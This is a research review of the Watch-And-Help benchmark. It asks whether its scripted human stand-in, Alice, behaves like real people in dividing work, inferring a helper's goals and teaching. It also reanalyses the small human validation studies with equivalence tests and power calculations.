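A person who adapts well also has to decide which jobs to leave to the partner. In *Rationality in Joint Action*, Török, Pomiechowska and colleagues (2019) tested whether people consider the partner's effort as well as their own. In each of twelve pairs, two strangers stood on opposite sides of a large touch screen. One dragged a ball to either of two gaps in a wall, and the other dragged it from there to the goal. Barriers made the routes differ in length, so the first person's choice of gap determined how far each of them had to move. The pairs were told not to talk.

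The first person chose the shortest route for the pair 97% of the time when it required more work from them, and 85% of the time when it required less work from them and more from their partner. When both routes were equally long in total, they took the longer share themselves in 79% of trials. People who did the whole task alone tended to do the opposite in these equal trials, choosing the nearer gap 67% of the time. The result for the pairs held in another experiment where the same person always made the choice, so it did not depend on taking turns.

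People at home would be more likely than the scripted Alice to find the 6-step solution to the two-plate problem. She plans as if she had to do everything herself, so the distance the helper has to walk does not affect her choice.

Azaad and Sebanz (2025), in *Dyads use heuristics to minimise time costs during joint action*, doubt that people add up both partners' effort. In the ball task, the shorter route saved both effort and time, and neither person could start the next trial until both had finished, so somebody who only wanted to finish sooner would have made the same choices. They raise the same objection to *Computing Joint Action Costs*, a later study which concluded that partners minimise the sum of their individual costs.

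To separate time from effort, Azaad and Sebanz had pairs choose between one person dragging an object alone and both people dragging one object each at the same time. In one condition, the joint goal was two fifths of the way across the playing area and the solo goal three fifths. The joint goal required more dragging in total (4/5 against 3/5) but took less time, because both people moved at once. In the first experiment, with 20 people, the joint goal became more popular when it was nearer, whether or not it required more total effort. A second experiment, with 24 people, ruled out simple laziness, because the leaders' choices did not change significantly when the solo option meant that their partner would do all the work.

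People also seemed to judge by distance without calculating the time. When a single tap on an object moved it instantly to its goal, distance no longer affected time or effort, yet 20 participants still tended to prefer nearer goals. This preference was not significant in another group of 20 who pressed a separate button instead of touching the objects.

The participants also liked working together for its own sake. In the first experiment, they chose the joint goal at least 59% of the time in every condition, even when it was no nearer than the solo goal and needed twice the dragging. This preference could make a person less efficient than the scripted Alice, for example by leading them to follow the helper into the kitchen when splitting up would be faster.

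These findings show that people, though not ideal teammates, differ from a planner that ignores its partner. But the dragging tasks took seconds and the participants could see everything, whereas in Watch-And-Help the helper is often in another room, and a person may not know how far it has to walk. Azaad and Sebanz suggest that people may calculate more carefully when a poor choice has worse consequences for them, as it can when they are lifting real objects.

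### What do people think their partner is trying to do?

Before a person can leave the right job to a helper, they have to guess which job the helper is doing. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) gives an example much like the one with the two plates. A person and an AI agent need a hydrant and a fire extinguisher to put out a fire, and the person is closer to the hydrant. An agent that expects the person to ignore it will make the long trip to the extinguisher. If the person watches where the agent is going, the agent can walk towards the hydrant and let the person get the extinguisher, which is faster overall.

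The researchers tested this idea in an 8-by-8 grid. The person could reach one of two goals, the AI agent could reach one of two others, and they scored if they ended at goals of the same type, such as two stars. They could see each other move but could not communicate.

In one experiment, 300 people watched sequences of 4 to 8 moves and guessed where each player was heading. When the agents were not trying to make their goals clear, people guessed correctly only about 55% to 60% of the time, slightly better than chance. A realistic Alice should therefore often have wrong expectations about the helper, and giving her perfect knowledge of its goal would also be unrealistic.

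People can do better when they and their helper can tell each other what they want. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Agent Coordination in Games under Incomplete Information via Multi-Step Intent*, used a maze game in which a person and an agent move the same token but see different walls. Each can mark a series of squares that they would like the other to move the token through. The success rate with an agent that planned around these requests was 18.52% higher than with one that followed the shortest path it could find, and 5.56% higher than with one that could use a request for only one step. Participants also reported less frustration and mental effort. In Watch-And-Help, the scripted Alice cannot make or receive such requests.

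Yu and colleagues also show how a partner that does not adapt can distort a comparison between helpers. They trained one agent, Behavior-AI, to work with a model of how people move that takes no account of the agent's intentions. They trained another, Belief-AI, with a model that also guesses the agent's goal and responds to it. They then paired both agents with both kinds of simulated person over 10,000 test cases:

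| Simulated person | Score with Behavior-AI | Score with Belief-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Does not guess the agent's goal | 0.633 | 0.576 |
| Guesses the agent's goal and responds | 0.657 | 0.768 |

Which agent does better depends on the simulated person it is tested with. To find out which ranking applied to real people, the researchers assigned each of 400 participants to play 30 games with one of five agents. Belief-AI did best, and its advantage over Behavior-AI was statistically significant (p < 0.0001). Testing only with the simulated person who does not guess would have led the researchers to pick the wrong agent.

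The model of human movement behind that simulated person correctly predicted 73% of what people did in the final experiment. A stand-in can therefore match most of a person's actions and still make the wrong helper score higher, if it misses the actions in which people respond to their partner. The grid is much simpler than a home, and the scripted Alice is a planner, not a model trained on people's moves. But she shares the limitation that caused the reversal, so a helper that relies on people to notice what it is doing could score worse with her than it would with real people.

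## Do people teach a helper, and does the scripted Alice?

People often change how they do a task when they know somebody is learning from it. The scripted Alice never does, because her planner searches for a short way to reach her goal without accounting for what her actions reveal. She would gain nothing by teaching the helpers that Puig and colleagues tested, because they settle on a goal before they start helping. Teaching would matter more for a helper that keeps learning while it works.

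### Doing a task and showing it

Teaching behaviour here means choosing actions partly for what an observer can learn from them about the goal. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes showing a task from doing it, using the example of cooking a chicken. Someone cooking one for dinner works as quickly as they safely can, but someone showing a beginner how to do it might make a point of washing their hands in full view, so that the beginner learns to keep raw meat away from other food.

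In the Watch stage, Alice only does the task. The planner, working alone, produced her recordings and the 5,303 extra ones that Puig and colleagues used to train the network that infers her goal. None of these recordings includes an action meant to make the goal clearer.

Alice's demonstrations are still informative, because each one runs until the chore is finished and everything she wanted is in place. A network given only the last moment of the recording recognized her goal with a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.75, compared with 0.08 and 0.09 for guessing. A network given Alice's actions instead of the states of the home reached 0.99 on both. Teaching could therefore add little when the goal stays within one activity. Recognition is much worse when a goal mixes two activities, but Puig and colleagues attribute that to the network overfitting to the combinations in its training data,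 and a clearer demonstration might not fix it.

Teaching is worth more when the helper has to act before the chore is finished, as it does in the Help stage.

### An example with two kinds of glass

Suppose Alice wants two plates and two glasses on the dinner table, and the helper doesn't know whether she wants wine glasses or water glasses. It gives each goal a probability of 0.5 and watches her first move. The plates are close to her, so whichever glasses she wants, she starts with a plate 90% of the time and with one of the right glasses 10% of the time. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Bayes' rule then gives the helper's new probability for the wine-glass goal:

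P(wine | move) = 0.5 × P(move | wine) ÷ [0.5 × P(move | wine) + 0.5 × P(move | water)]

If she takes a plate, the probability that she wants wine glasses is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.45) = 0.5, and the helper has learned nothing about which glasses she wants. If she takes a wine glass, the probability is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0) = 1. Although the helper expected a plate, it can now be certain, because she would never have started with a wine glass if she wanted water glasses.

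Starting with the wine glass costs Alice three extra steps. Whether that is worth it depends on what the helper does with the information. Say it is standing by the glasses and fetches one straight away, and that the right glass saves Alice S steps while the wrong one saves her none. If she starts with a plate, the helper has to guess and saves her 0.5S steps on average. If she starts with the wine glass, it saves her S. The detour pays when

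S − 0.5S > 3, or S > 6.

If the right glass saves 10 steps, she gains 2 steps on average by taking the detour. If it saves only 4, she loses 1.

More generally, if the helper would guess correctly with probability p, the condition is (1 − p) × S > 3. With p = 0.9, the right glass would have to save her more than 30 steps, so she has little reason to teach a helper that has probably understood already.

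A cautious helper might wait instead of guessing. If Alice would otherwise have reached the glasses ten steps later, her detour lets the helper start ten steps sooner, and she saves time overall if that head start saves her more than the three steps the detour adds. But the detour loses most of its value if the helper can reach a plate, because both goals need two plates and the helper can fetch one while it waits to see which glass she picks up.

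The scripted Alice does none of these calculations. She may start with the wine glass by chance or because her search happens to produce that order, but not to inform the helper. The helper would still learn just as much from seeing her do it.

### Why efficient work can be a poor choice

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the general version of this argument. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what somebody wants from how they behave, and it usually assumes that they behave as if nobody were watching. The paper points out that a person teaching a robot to get coffee would do better to explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is than to make a cup as efficiently as possible.

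Helping a person can be modeled as a game in which the person and the robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. Both get more reward when the robot understands the person better, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even without a separate bonus for teaching.

The example is a small factory that makes paperclips and staples. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. At the start, the robot knows only that θ is between 0 and 1, and it assumes that the person makes whatever she values most.

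If θ = 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so someone ignoring the robot would make two staples. The robot would then conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. Making one of each loses her 0.02 at first, but the robot then concludes that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

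Counting her own two items, one of each gives a total of 51, and two staples give 92(1 − θ). One of each is therefore better when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.446) and, by symmetry, 51/92 (about 0.554). Someone who ignored the robot would choose one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in some games, like this one, efficient behaviour is a poor choice for someone with a learning helper, but they don't show that it usually is. The factory example also makes the case for teaching look strong, because the robot produces at least 45 times as much as the person. In a Watch-And-Help episode, Alice and the helper share one short chore, so three lost steps are a much larger share of what she could gain.

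In a simulation, the team compared efficient demonstrations with ones designed to inform the robot, using 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences in each condition. The robot learned more from the informative ones on all three measures. The team concludes that designers should expect experienced users to demonstrate in ways that help the robot learn quickly, but this is a prediction that the simulation did not test on people.

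*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives the best joint strategy for a kitchen task much like the one with the glasses. The person wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes). On each turn, the person and the robot can each prepare one ingredient or nothing. In the best strategy, the robot starts with meat, which both recipes need. The person prepares tomatoes if they want soup and does nothing if they want a sandwich.

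Doing nothing works as a signal because the robot can reason that the person would have prepared tomatoes if she wanted soup. The signal would fail if the robot did not know this convention and thought she was slow or distracted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the best joint strategy assumes the two sides have agreed on it beforehand, and that nobody can program a person to follow it.

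Ordinary teaching depends less on such agreements. In simulations with four recipes, Malik and colleagues averaged results over robots with different assumptions about the simulated person. She got the right meal about 94% of the time when she taught and 70% when she did not. When her choices were partly random, these rates fell to 91% and 41%. When she taught and always chose her best action, even a robot that did not expect teaching succeeded every time, provided it expected her to choose well.

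### What do people do when someone is learning from them?

Ho and colleagues tested whether people behave like the teachers in these models. In their own model, the observer sees a path and uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal, assuming that the person is simply doing the task. The teacher works from the observer's likely conclusion:

P(teacher chooses a path) ∝ P(observer infers the right goal from it)^α

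The exponent α sets how consistently the teacher picks the clearest path. In the example with the glasses, the observer gives the right goal a probability of 0.5 after a plate, 1 after a wine glass and 0 after a water glass. A teacher with α = 1 would start with the wine glass two thirds of the time, and one with α = 3 would do so 89% of the time, compared with 10% for someone just doing the task. This version of the model ignores the three extra steps, so it describes a teacher who doesn't mind taking them.

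Their first experiment is in effect a study of legible motion, which is movement that lets an observer identify the goal early. Sixty people recruited online (the analysis left one out) moved through a grid with three possible goals. The "doing" group earned a bonus for each correct goal they reached, while the "showing" group's bonus depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, the researchers counted how often people arrived from the direction that best ruled out the alternatives. Out of three trials per goal, the showing group did this 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 for the doing group (p < 0.001). Reaching the goal would have identified it anyway, so the showing group revealed it earlier than they had to.

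The model predicted no difference for the third goal, but the showing group more often took a path with several changes of direction (0.83 trials against 0.26, p = 0.03). Ho and colleagues suggest that people swerved to make it clearer that they were then heading straight for the goal, which an Alice built on the model would not have done.

The second experiment, also with 60 people (two excluded), used tiles in three colours. Stepping on a colour was either safe or lost the participant two points, and the participants knew which. Those doing the task took efficient routes. Those showing it visited more kinds of safe tile, walked on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, and sometimes looped back and forth between two safe colours. The showing group scored 0.50 on a measure of the variety of coloured tiles visited, and the doing group scored 0.39 (p < 0.01). A standard inverse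 reinforcement learning program, which assumed that nobody was teaching it, learned the value of the tiles better from the showing group.

A demonstration can also teach an observer about things other than the goal. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues describe how a person can change an observer's beliefs about the world by changing what the observer thinks the person is doing. In a kitchen, someone might open a cabinet she doesn't need and step aside so the helper can see the glasses, whereas the scripted Alice opens cabinets only for her own purposes.

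Small changes in movement may be enough to show a helper what someone is trying to do. In a 2024 study that forms part of Dockendorff's doctoral thesis, changing the early part of an action in order to communicate helped people predict its more distant goal. Alice has little opportunity to do this in VirtualHome-Social, because when she walks to a cabinet, her planner does not choose the path to signal her goal. A real player could exaggerate a turn by steering with the arrow keys, but clicking on the cabinet is easier.

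The evidence from people working alongside a robot is much weaker. Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots. They introduced one as a "student" that expected teaching and the other as an "observer" that would learn by watching. In each task, the pair had two turns to finish one of two to five possible recipes. Overall, the student robot was only marginally better (p = 0.08). It was clearly better with five recipes and about the same with fewer. Ten of the 12 people preferred the student robot.

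Many participants reported behaving in much the same way with both robots, and one said she chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible. This suggests they were teaching, but the evidence is mainly self-reported, because the study compared two robots rather than people with and without a learner. Ten participants had a technical background. Malik and colleagues also warn that a two-turn task may make teaching unusually easy.

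The experiments by Ho and colleagues make the right comparison. They show that people teach when they know about the learner, have a reason to care how well it does, and can see all of a small grid, but they don't show how often someone would teach while searching an apartment for forks.

### Should a helper assume that a person is teaching?

If some people teach and others do not, a helper can wrongly assume that a person is teaching or wrongly assume that they are not. Milli and Dragan (2019) asked which mistake is worse in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*. In their example, a robot has to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed, and it watches a person choose the pavement over the grass.

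Someone who is just walking would use the pavement half the time even if the grass were allowed. Starting from even odds, seeing her take the pavement lowers the probability that the grass is allowed to 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.5) = 1/3. A teacher would always walk on the grass if it were allowed, so a robot that assumes she is teaching concludes that the grass is definitely forbidden. If she was not teaching, that conclusion is far too strong. A household helper that sees Alice start with a plate could make the same mistake by ruling out that she wants any glasses.

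Milli and Dragan prove a ranking for all games in which the person and the robot share a payoff. Write U(teaches, expects doing) for the payoff when the person teaches and the robot assumes that she does not, and so on. Then

U(teaches, expects teaching) ≥ U(teaches, expects doing) ≥ U(does, expects doing) ≥ U(does, expects teaching).

The outer two steps hold because each robot is by definition the best partner for the kind of person it expects. The middle step holds because the teacher chose her behaviour to suit a robot that expects doing, so she does at least as well with it as a non-teacher would. A robot that expects doing therefore always does at least as well with a teacher as a robot that expects teaching does with a non-teacher.

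This makes a robot that expects people to do the task rather than teach safer in the worst case, but not necessarily better on average. Suppose the four payoffs are 1, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45, which fits the ranking. The robot that expects teaching then scores 0.4 more than the other robot with a teacher and only 0.05 less with a non-teacher. If one person in five taught, it would do better on average.

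Milli and Dragan found stronger evidence for caution when they gave both robots the recordings of people from the coloured-tile experiment. As the ranking predicts, the robot that expected people to teach did significantly worse with people who were only doing the task than the other robot did with people who were teaching. Even with people who were trying to teach, the robot that expected them only to do the task did slightly better than the robot that expected teaching, although this difference was not significant.

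One reason is that people teach inconsistently. The model of doing was the better fit for 89.7% of people who were only doing the task, but the model of teaching was the better fit for only 70.0% of those who were supposed to be teaching. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the model 70% of the time, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, while the other robot's accuracy hardly changed. But 90% would still have been the better score, so inconsistency explains only part of the result. Real people must also have departed from the model in other ways, perhaps through habits like the swerving paths in the first experiment.

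A model that mixed doing and teaching predicted the participants' moves far better than either model alone, but the robot inferred the tile values no better with it. Milli and Dragan give a small example with nine observations where the model that predicts behaviour better gives a lower probability to the right explanations (0.125 against 0.148, after correcting a misprinted exponent). At home, a model of Alice could be excellent at predicting when she will close doors but poor at predicting which glass she will pick up first, and only her choice of glass would help the helper infer her goal.

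A helper developed with the scripted Alice is right to assume that she is only doing her task. If the ranking carries over, that helper should also cope with people who teach. But the ranking covers robots that respond optimally to the behaviour they expect, and the goal network in Watch-And-Help is an approximation trained on planner recordings. A person who carries a glass round the kitchen to draw attention to it would produce a recording unlike any of those, and the network might well infer the wrong goal from it. Puig and colleagues describe no test with recordings of people trying to teach.

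### When would people not teach?

A person has no reason to teach a helper they haven't noticed. In the experiments by Ho and colleagues, people who did the task without an audience took efficient routes. If a household robot learned from recordings its owner didn't know about, the scripted Alice could be a reasonable stand-in for the owner in this respect. People may also stop teaching once the helper seems to understand. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021), a review, cites evidence that the feedback people give a learning agent depends on the stage it has reached.

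Teaching also takes effort. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey of how robots learn from demonstrations, notes that people may find it easier to do a task nearly as well as they can than to teach it in the best way, because a teacher also has to think about how the robot learns. In Watch-And-Help, players would have to do this while remembering up to eight goal predicates and which cabinets they had already opened. They also had a time limit, and Puig and colleagues asked them to finish quickly, so they had a reason to teach only if they expected the helper to respond.

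People may also make less effort for a machine. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley cite a finding that people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding when they believed their partner was an AI. Repairing a misunderstanding differs from preventing one by teaching, but both require people to care what their partner has understood.

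In many homes, the obvious alternative is to say "wine glasses, please", which would settle the question in the example without a three-step detour. *Show or Tell?* (2020) compared teaching through language with teaching by demonstration in a cooperative game. Language suffered more when the teacher and the learner saw different things, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information. Alice and the helper are often in different rooms, so the helper could easily misunderstand "the glass on the left", while "wine glasses" should be safe. The helper would not see a demonstration in another room.

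Players in Watch-And-Help could not talk to the helper, so they could communicate with it only through their actions. This could have led them to teach it more than people would at home, if they thought to do so.

### Teaching during the Help stage

The original helper could not have learned from them anyway, because it keeps its estimate from the recording throughout the Help stage. If the estimate already includes wine glasses, Alice loses three steps by starting with one, and the helper learns nothing new. If it includes water glasses instead, she loses the same three steps, and the helper will keep fetching water glasses whatever she does.

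With such a helper, working efficiently is the right choice, and the scripted Alice does this without reasoning about the helper. A real player might start by teaching and give up when nothing changed. The lack of teaching becomes a problem for helpers that revise their estimate while they work, because tests with the scripted Alice would measure how well they learn from a partner that never teaches.

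An Alice who teaches would not need a completely new planner. The model of a teacher that Milli and Dragan took over from Ho and colleagues adds a bonus to the ordinary reward of each step:

new reward = ordinary reward + κ × (increase in the observer's probability for the true goal)

Setting κ to zero gives someone who is only doing the task, like the scripted Alice, and larger values give a keener teacher.

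This formula suits a learner that acts only after the demonstration is over, but in the Help stage Alice would never take the detour unless later rewards counted for less. The bonuses over an episode add up to the total rise in the helper's probability, which goes from 0.5 to 1 whether she picks up the wine glass first or last, so she would earn 0.5κ either way. Rewarding her at every step for the helper's current probability would fix this. If a plate-first start left the helper at 0.5 for ten more steps, the detour would earn her an extra 10 × 0.5κ = 5κ. Three extra steps would lower the benchmark's cumulative reward by 3 × 0.004 = 0.012, so she would take the detour when κ is above 0.0024.

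No single value of κ is likely to represent everybody. When Milli and Dragan estimated how much of each participant's behaviour came from the teaching model, the estimates tended to fall into two groups, so giving Alice a different value in each episode would be more realistic. She would also need a model of how the helper learns, and if that model were wrong, her detours could slow her down without the helper learning anything from them.

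## What did the comparisons with real users find?

Researchers have compared the scripted Alice with real people in four small studies, all by members of the group that built her. In the three from the Watch-And-Help paper, some people did the chores alone, others did them with a helper, and viewers judged recordings for human likeness. The fourth, in *NOPA*, used a helper that infers the goal while it works. Only one of the differences the teams tested was statistically significant. Puig and colleagues conclude that working with the scripted Alice is in general "comparable to collaboration with real humans". The results are compatible with that conclusion, but also with differences large enough to mislead someone choosing between helpers.

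### People working alone

Six people controlled Alice through the web interface, without a helper. They worked on 30 tasks from the test set, six from each of the five activities. Two people did each task, and the team used the mean of their step counts.

The players took slightly fewer steps than the scripted Alice. A paired t-test, which compares the average difference per task with how much those differences vary, gave t(29) = −1.63 and p = .11. If people and the planner really took the same number of steps on average, a gap at least this large would appear in about 11% of studies of this size.

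The scripted Alice and the players can take a similar number of steps and still behave differently. Alice closes cabinets by rule, while the players were told to finish as fast as possible and so had no reason to close anything. Some of the players' small lead may come from leaving doors open. Without the rule, Alice might have matched them on steps while still searching unlikely places, such as the fridge for wine glasses.

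The solo runs also served as the baseline for measuring speedup with real people. This adds noise to the speedup, because the person who had a helper was not necessarily one of the two whose solo runs set the baseline. If two slow players average 100 steps alone, and a quicker player finishes the same task in 80 steps beside a helper that does nothing, the measured speedup is still 100/80 − 1 = 0.25.

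### Do viewers think she acts like a person?

For each of the 30 tasks, Puig and colleagues picked one recording of a human player and one of the scripted Alice. Eight other people each watched 15 of these 60 recordings, so each recording received two ratings on average. The viewers knew the goal and rated how far they agreed that the character behaved like a human with that goal in that apartment, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The team asked them to judge the actions and ignore the animation.

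The scripted Alice averaged 3.38 and the human players 3.72, a difference that was not significant (t(29) = −1.35, p = .19). Viewers were not very sure about the real people either, who scored 0.72 above the neutral point of 3. Alice scored 0.38 above it, about half as much. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published figures, runs from Alice scoring about 0.86 lower than the human players to about 0.18 higher, so the true gap could be larger than the human players' whole margin above neutral.

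The viewers' comments are more informative than the average ratings. Viewers found Alice similar to a person most of the time, though she sometimes searched in an odd order. An average rating can't show how much these odd searches matter to a helper. If the helper expects her to search the kitchen but she goes to the bedroom, it may plan its next twenty steps around the wrong guess. The recordings also showed people and the planner working alone, so the ratings don't show how either behaves with a helper.

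### People working with a helper

The main study had 12 people and 90 trials on the same 30 tasks, which works out to one trial for each task with each of the three helpers (HP, Hybrid and HP-RG). Each person did seven or eight trials, with helpers chosen at random but at least two trials with each. Puig and colleagues gave HP-RG the same random goals it had pursued with the scripted Alice, so a luckier draw of goals can't explain why it did better with people than with Alice.

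After each trial, the player rated the helper from 1 to 7 on three questions:

| Question | 1 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much did it know about the true goal? | No knowledge | Some knowledge | Perfect knowledge |
| How helpful was it? | Hurting | Neutral | Very helpful |
| Would you trust it to do its job? | No trust | Neutral | Full trust |

The players' ratings were consistent with the objective scores. The two could have differed, since a helper could save steps and still be unpleasant to work with. The ratings don't show whether the scripted Alice resembles a person, because she has no opinion of her helpers to compare with the players'. The helpers were also fairly easy to rate, as one of the three often undid the players' work.

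The three helpers ranked in the same order with people as with the scripted Alice. All three averaged a lower cumulative reward per task with the scripted Alice, but the difference was significant only for HP-RG (t(29) = −2.36, p = .03), not for HP (t(29) = −1.78, p = .1) or Hybrid (t(29) = −0.5, p = .62). HP-RG succeeded more often with people, who could get out of the wine-glass loop.

A higher reward with people does not necessarily mean that the helper helped them more. The reward counts all the steps in an episode, so it also depends on the person's own speed. In an invented example, a person takes 90 steps alone and 60 with a helper, while the scripted Alice takes 120 and 80. The speedup is 0.5 for both, but the reward is 0.76 with the person and 0.68 with Alice. The players' small advantage when working alone could therefore account for part of the difference with HP. Puig and colleagues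 say that none of the other objective measures differed significantly, but for this study they print test results only for the reward.

### The online version

The human study in *NOPA* had 10 participants, with an average age of 32.3, none of whom had used the system before. They did 40 trials on 10 test episodes. In each trial, a participant worked either alone or with one of three helpers: NOPA, a planner that pursues the single most probable goal, or a planner with a random goal. Participants did not know which helper they had.

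The helpers again ranked in the same order. For NOPA, the difference between helping people and helping the planner was not significant (t(9) = 0.87, p = .40). The team reports no such test for the other two helpers.

This study is smaller than the first, and everyone could see the whole home, so nobody had to guess where the glasses were. A close match between the planner and people in these conditions is therefore little evidence that they would match in the original task, where Alice has to search.

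### Does "not significant" mean "the same"?

A non-significant result means that the data do not provide strong evidence of a difference. This can happen because there is hardly any difference, or because the study was too small or the results too variable to detect one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, shows that psychologists often treat such a result as evidence of no difference. He found 108 articles in one journal that used the words "no effect", almost all on the basis of a non-significant test. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, still call this one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature.

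The published t values are enough to work out how large a difference each study leaves open. In a paired test with n pairs,

t = average difference ÷ (standard deviation of the differences ÷ √n)

so dividing t by √n gives the average difference in standard deviations. Its 95% interval is approximately (t ± c) ÷ √n, where c is 2.045 for 30 pairs and 2.262 for 10.

| Comparison | Pairs | t | p | Standardized difference | 95% interval |
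|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps when working alone | 30 | −1.63 | .11 | −0.30 | −0.67 to 0.08 |
| Ratings of recordings | 30 | −1.35 | .19 | −0.25 | −0.62 to 0.13 |
| Reward with HP | 30 | −1.78 | .1 | −0.32 | −0.70 to 0.05 |
| Reward with Hybrid | 30 | −0.5 | .62 | −0.09 | −0.46 to 0.28 |
| Reward with HP-RG | 30 | −2.36 | .03 | −0.43 | −0.80 to −0.06 |
| Online study, NOPA | 10 | 0.87 | .40 | 0.28 | −0.44 to 0.99 |

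In the first five rows, a negative value means that people did better or seemed more human. The sign in the last row is harder to interpret because the paper does not specify which condition was subtracted from the other.

If the differences follow a bell curve, a difference of −0.32 means that HP would earn more with a person than with the scripted Alice on about 63% of tasks. The interval allows for anything from about 48% of tasks, which is practically no difference, to about 76%.

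Converting this result to steps requires an assumption about how much the rewards vary. If the standard deviation of the differences were 0.3 (an invented figure) and all the episodes succeeded, HP's episodes would be about 24 steps shorter with people on average, with an interval from 52 steps shorter to 4 steps longer. A difference of 24 steps would matter to a team comparing two helpers.

The contrast between HP and HP-RG looks much weaker when the differences are standardized. Puig and colleagues treat HP-RG as the exception and HP as a case where the partner makes no difference, but the standardized differences are −0.43 for HP-RG and −0.32 for HP, and only one passes the significance threshold. In favour of their reading, HP-RG's episodes probably vary more, because a failure scores −1, so the same number of standard deviations may be a larger difference in actual reward. They also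 offer an explanation for the HP-RG result and a recorded episode that illustrates it.

### How large a difference could the studies have missed?

Researchers usually call a study large enough if it would detect a real difference 80% of the time. A study with 30 pairs meets that standard if the difference is at least about 0.5 standard deviations, and one with 10 pairs if it is at least about 1.0. If the true difference were 0.3 standard deviations, a study with 30 pairs would miss it nearly two times in three.

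An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first decides which differences are too small to matter, for example anything between −0.5 and 0.5, and then tests whether the data rule out everything outside that range. In practice, the 90% interval has to lie entirely within the bounds. (It is 90% and not 95% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.)

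The choice of bounds decides a lot. When there is no theoretical or practical reason to choose particular ones, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that the study had enough power to detect. Applied to the published figures with bounds of ±0.5, this gives a mixed result:

- Hybrid passes, with a 90% interval of −0.40 to 0.22.
- HP fails, with −0.64 to −0.01.
- The steps taken alone fail, with −0.61 to 0.01.
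- The ratings of the recordings fail, with −0.56 to 0.06.

Hybrid is the only one of the three helpers that trained alongside the scripted Alice, and its pass is moderately good evidence that it did not do much worse, or much better, when a person took her place. If it had learned to rely on her peculiarities, we would expect its reward to drop with people, but its estimated reward was slightly higher. However, a bound of half a standard deviation is generous, and Hybrid would fail with bounds of ±0.3.

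The online study passes with its own bounds of ±1.0, since its 90% interval is −0.30 to 0.86. But a difference of 0.86 would mean that one kind of partner did better in about four episodes out of five. This is the weakness of setting bounds by sample size, because smaller studies can dismiss larger differences. Tomek and colleagues instead recommend basing the bounds on the size of difference that would change a decision. For a benchmark, that would be the smallest gap between two helpers that anybody would report as an improvement. Neither Watch-And-Help nor its online version specifies this gap.

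### Thirty tasks, but only twelve people

The intervals above are probably too narrow because they treat the 30 differences as independent. Each of the 12 players did two or three trials with each helper, and a player who is quick in one trial is likely to be quick in the next.

A standard correction divides the number of pairs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per person and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between players. With m = 2.5 and an invented ρ of 0.3, the 30 pairs count as about 21 independent pairs (30 ÷ 1.45). HP's interval then widens to about −0.77 to 0.12. Repeated trials are a bigger problem in the solo study, because its six players did ten tasks each.

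Another limit is how many kinds of people take part, and giving each person more tasks doesn't help with that. If one person in ten has some habit that matters to a helper, such as following it around to see what it is doing, a group of 12 will include nobody with that habit 28% of the time, and a group of six will include nobody with it 53% of the time. Small groups are common in this field. *GOMA* also had 12 participants, in 60 trials, and *InteractiveWorld* (2026) had three, though *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) had 45.

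### Why is an unchanged ranking weak evidence?

Many uses of a benchmark depend more on which helper does best than on the exact scores. Both studies found the same ranking with people as with the scripted Alice. This supports using Alice as a stand-in for those purposes, although the ranking would have been hard to change.

Each study compared three helpers, one of which had a random goal. Almost any stand-in would rank that helper last, because a partner who wants a wine glass on the table will do badly with a helper that keeps putting it in the dishwasher. The other two helpers can be ranked in only two ways, so a stand-in that gave no information about which was better would still order them correctly half the time in one study, and a quarter of the time in both.

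A harder test would compare helpers that are all competent but help in different ways, as in the grid game of Yu and colleagues, where real people reversed the ranking. In Watch-And-Help, HP and Hybrid are the closest to such a pair. They have the same lower level and inferred goal, and neither relies on Alice to notice what it is doing, so there was little reason to expect people to reverse their order. Puig and colleagues report no test of whether HP's lead over Hybrid was significant with people, so the unchanged order may be due to chance.

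### What did the set-up keep people from showing?

The players received an exact goal, such as two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table, and only that goal counted. At home, people decide for themselves what they want. They change their minds halfway, or take a water glass when they can't find a wine glass. The studies couldn't show any of this, so they test how people pursue a fixed list of predicates once they have it, but not whether such a list is a good description of what a person wants from a helper.

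Players in Watch-And-Help were told to hurry, which matches the scoring rule but discourages things people do for other reasons, such as shutting cupboards or keeping the helper company. Azaad and Sebanz found that people often chose to work together even when it saved no effort, and the instruction discouraged any players with that preference from acting on it.

The interface limited the players to what the planner can see and do. They could not look into the next room, call out to the helper or point at a cabinet. Since the score counts steps, pausing to think affected it only if the pause used up a step.

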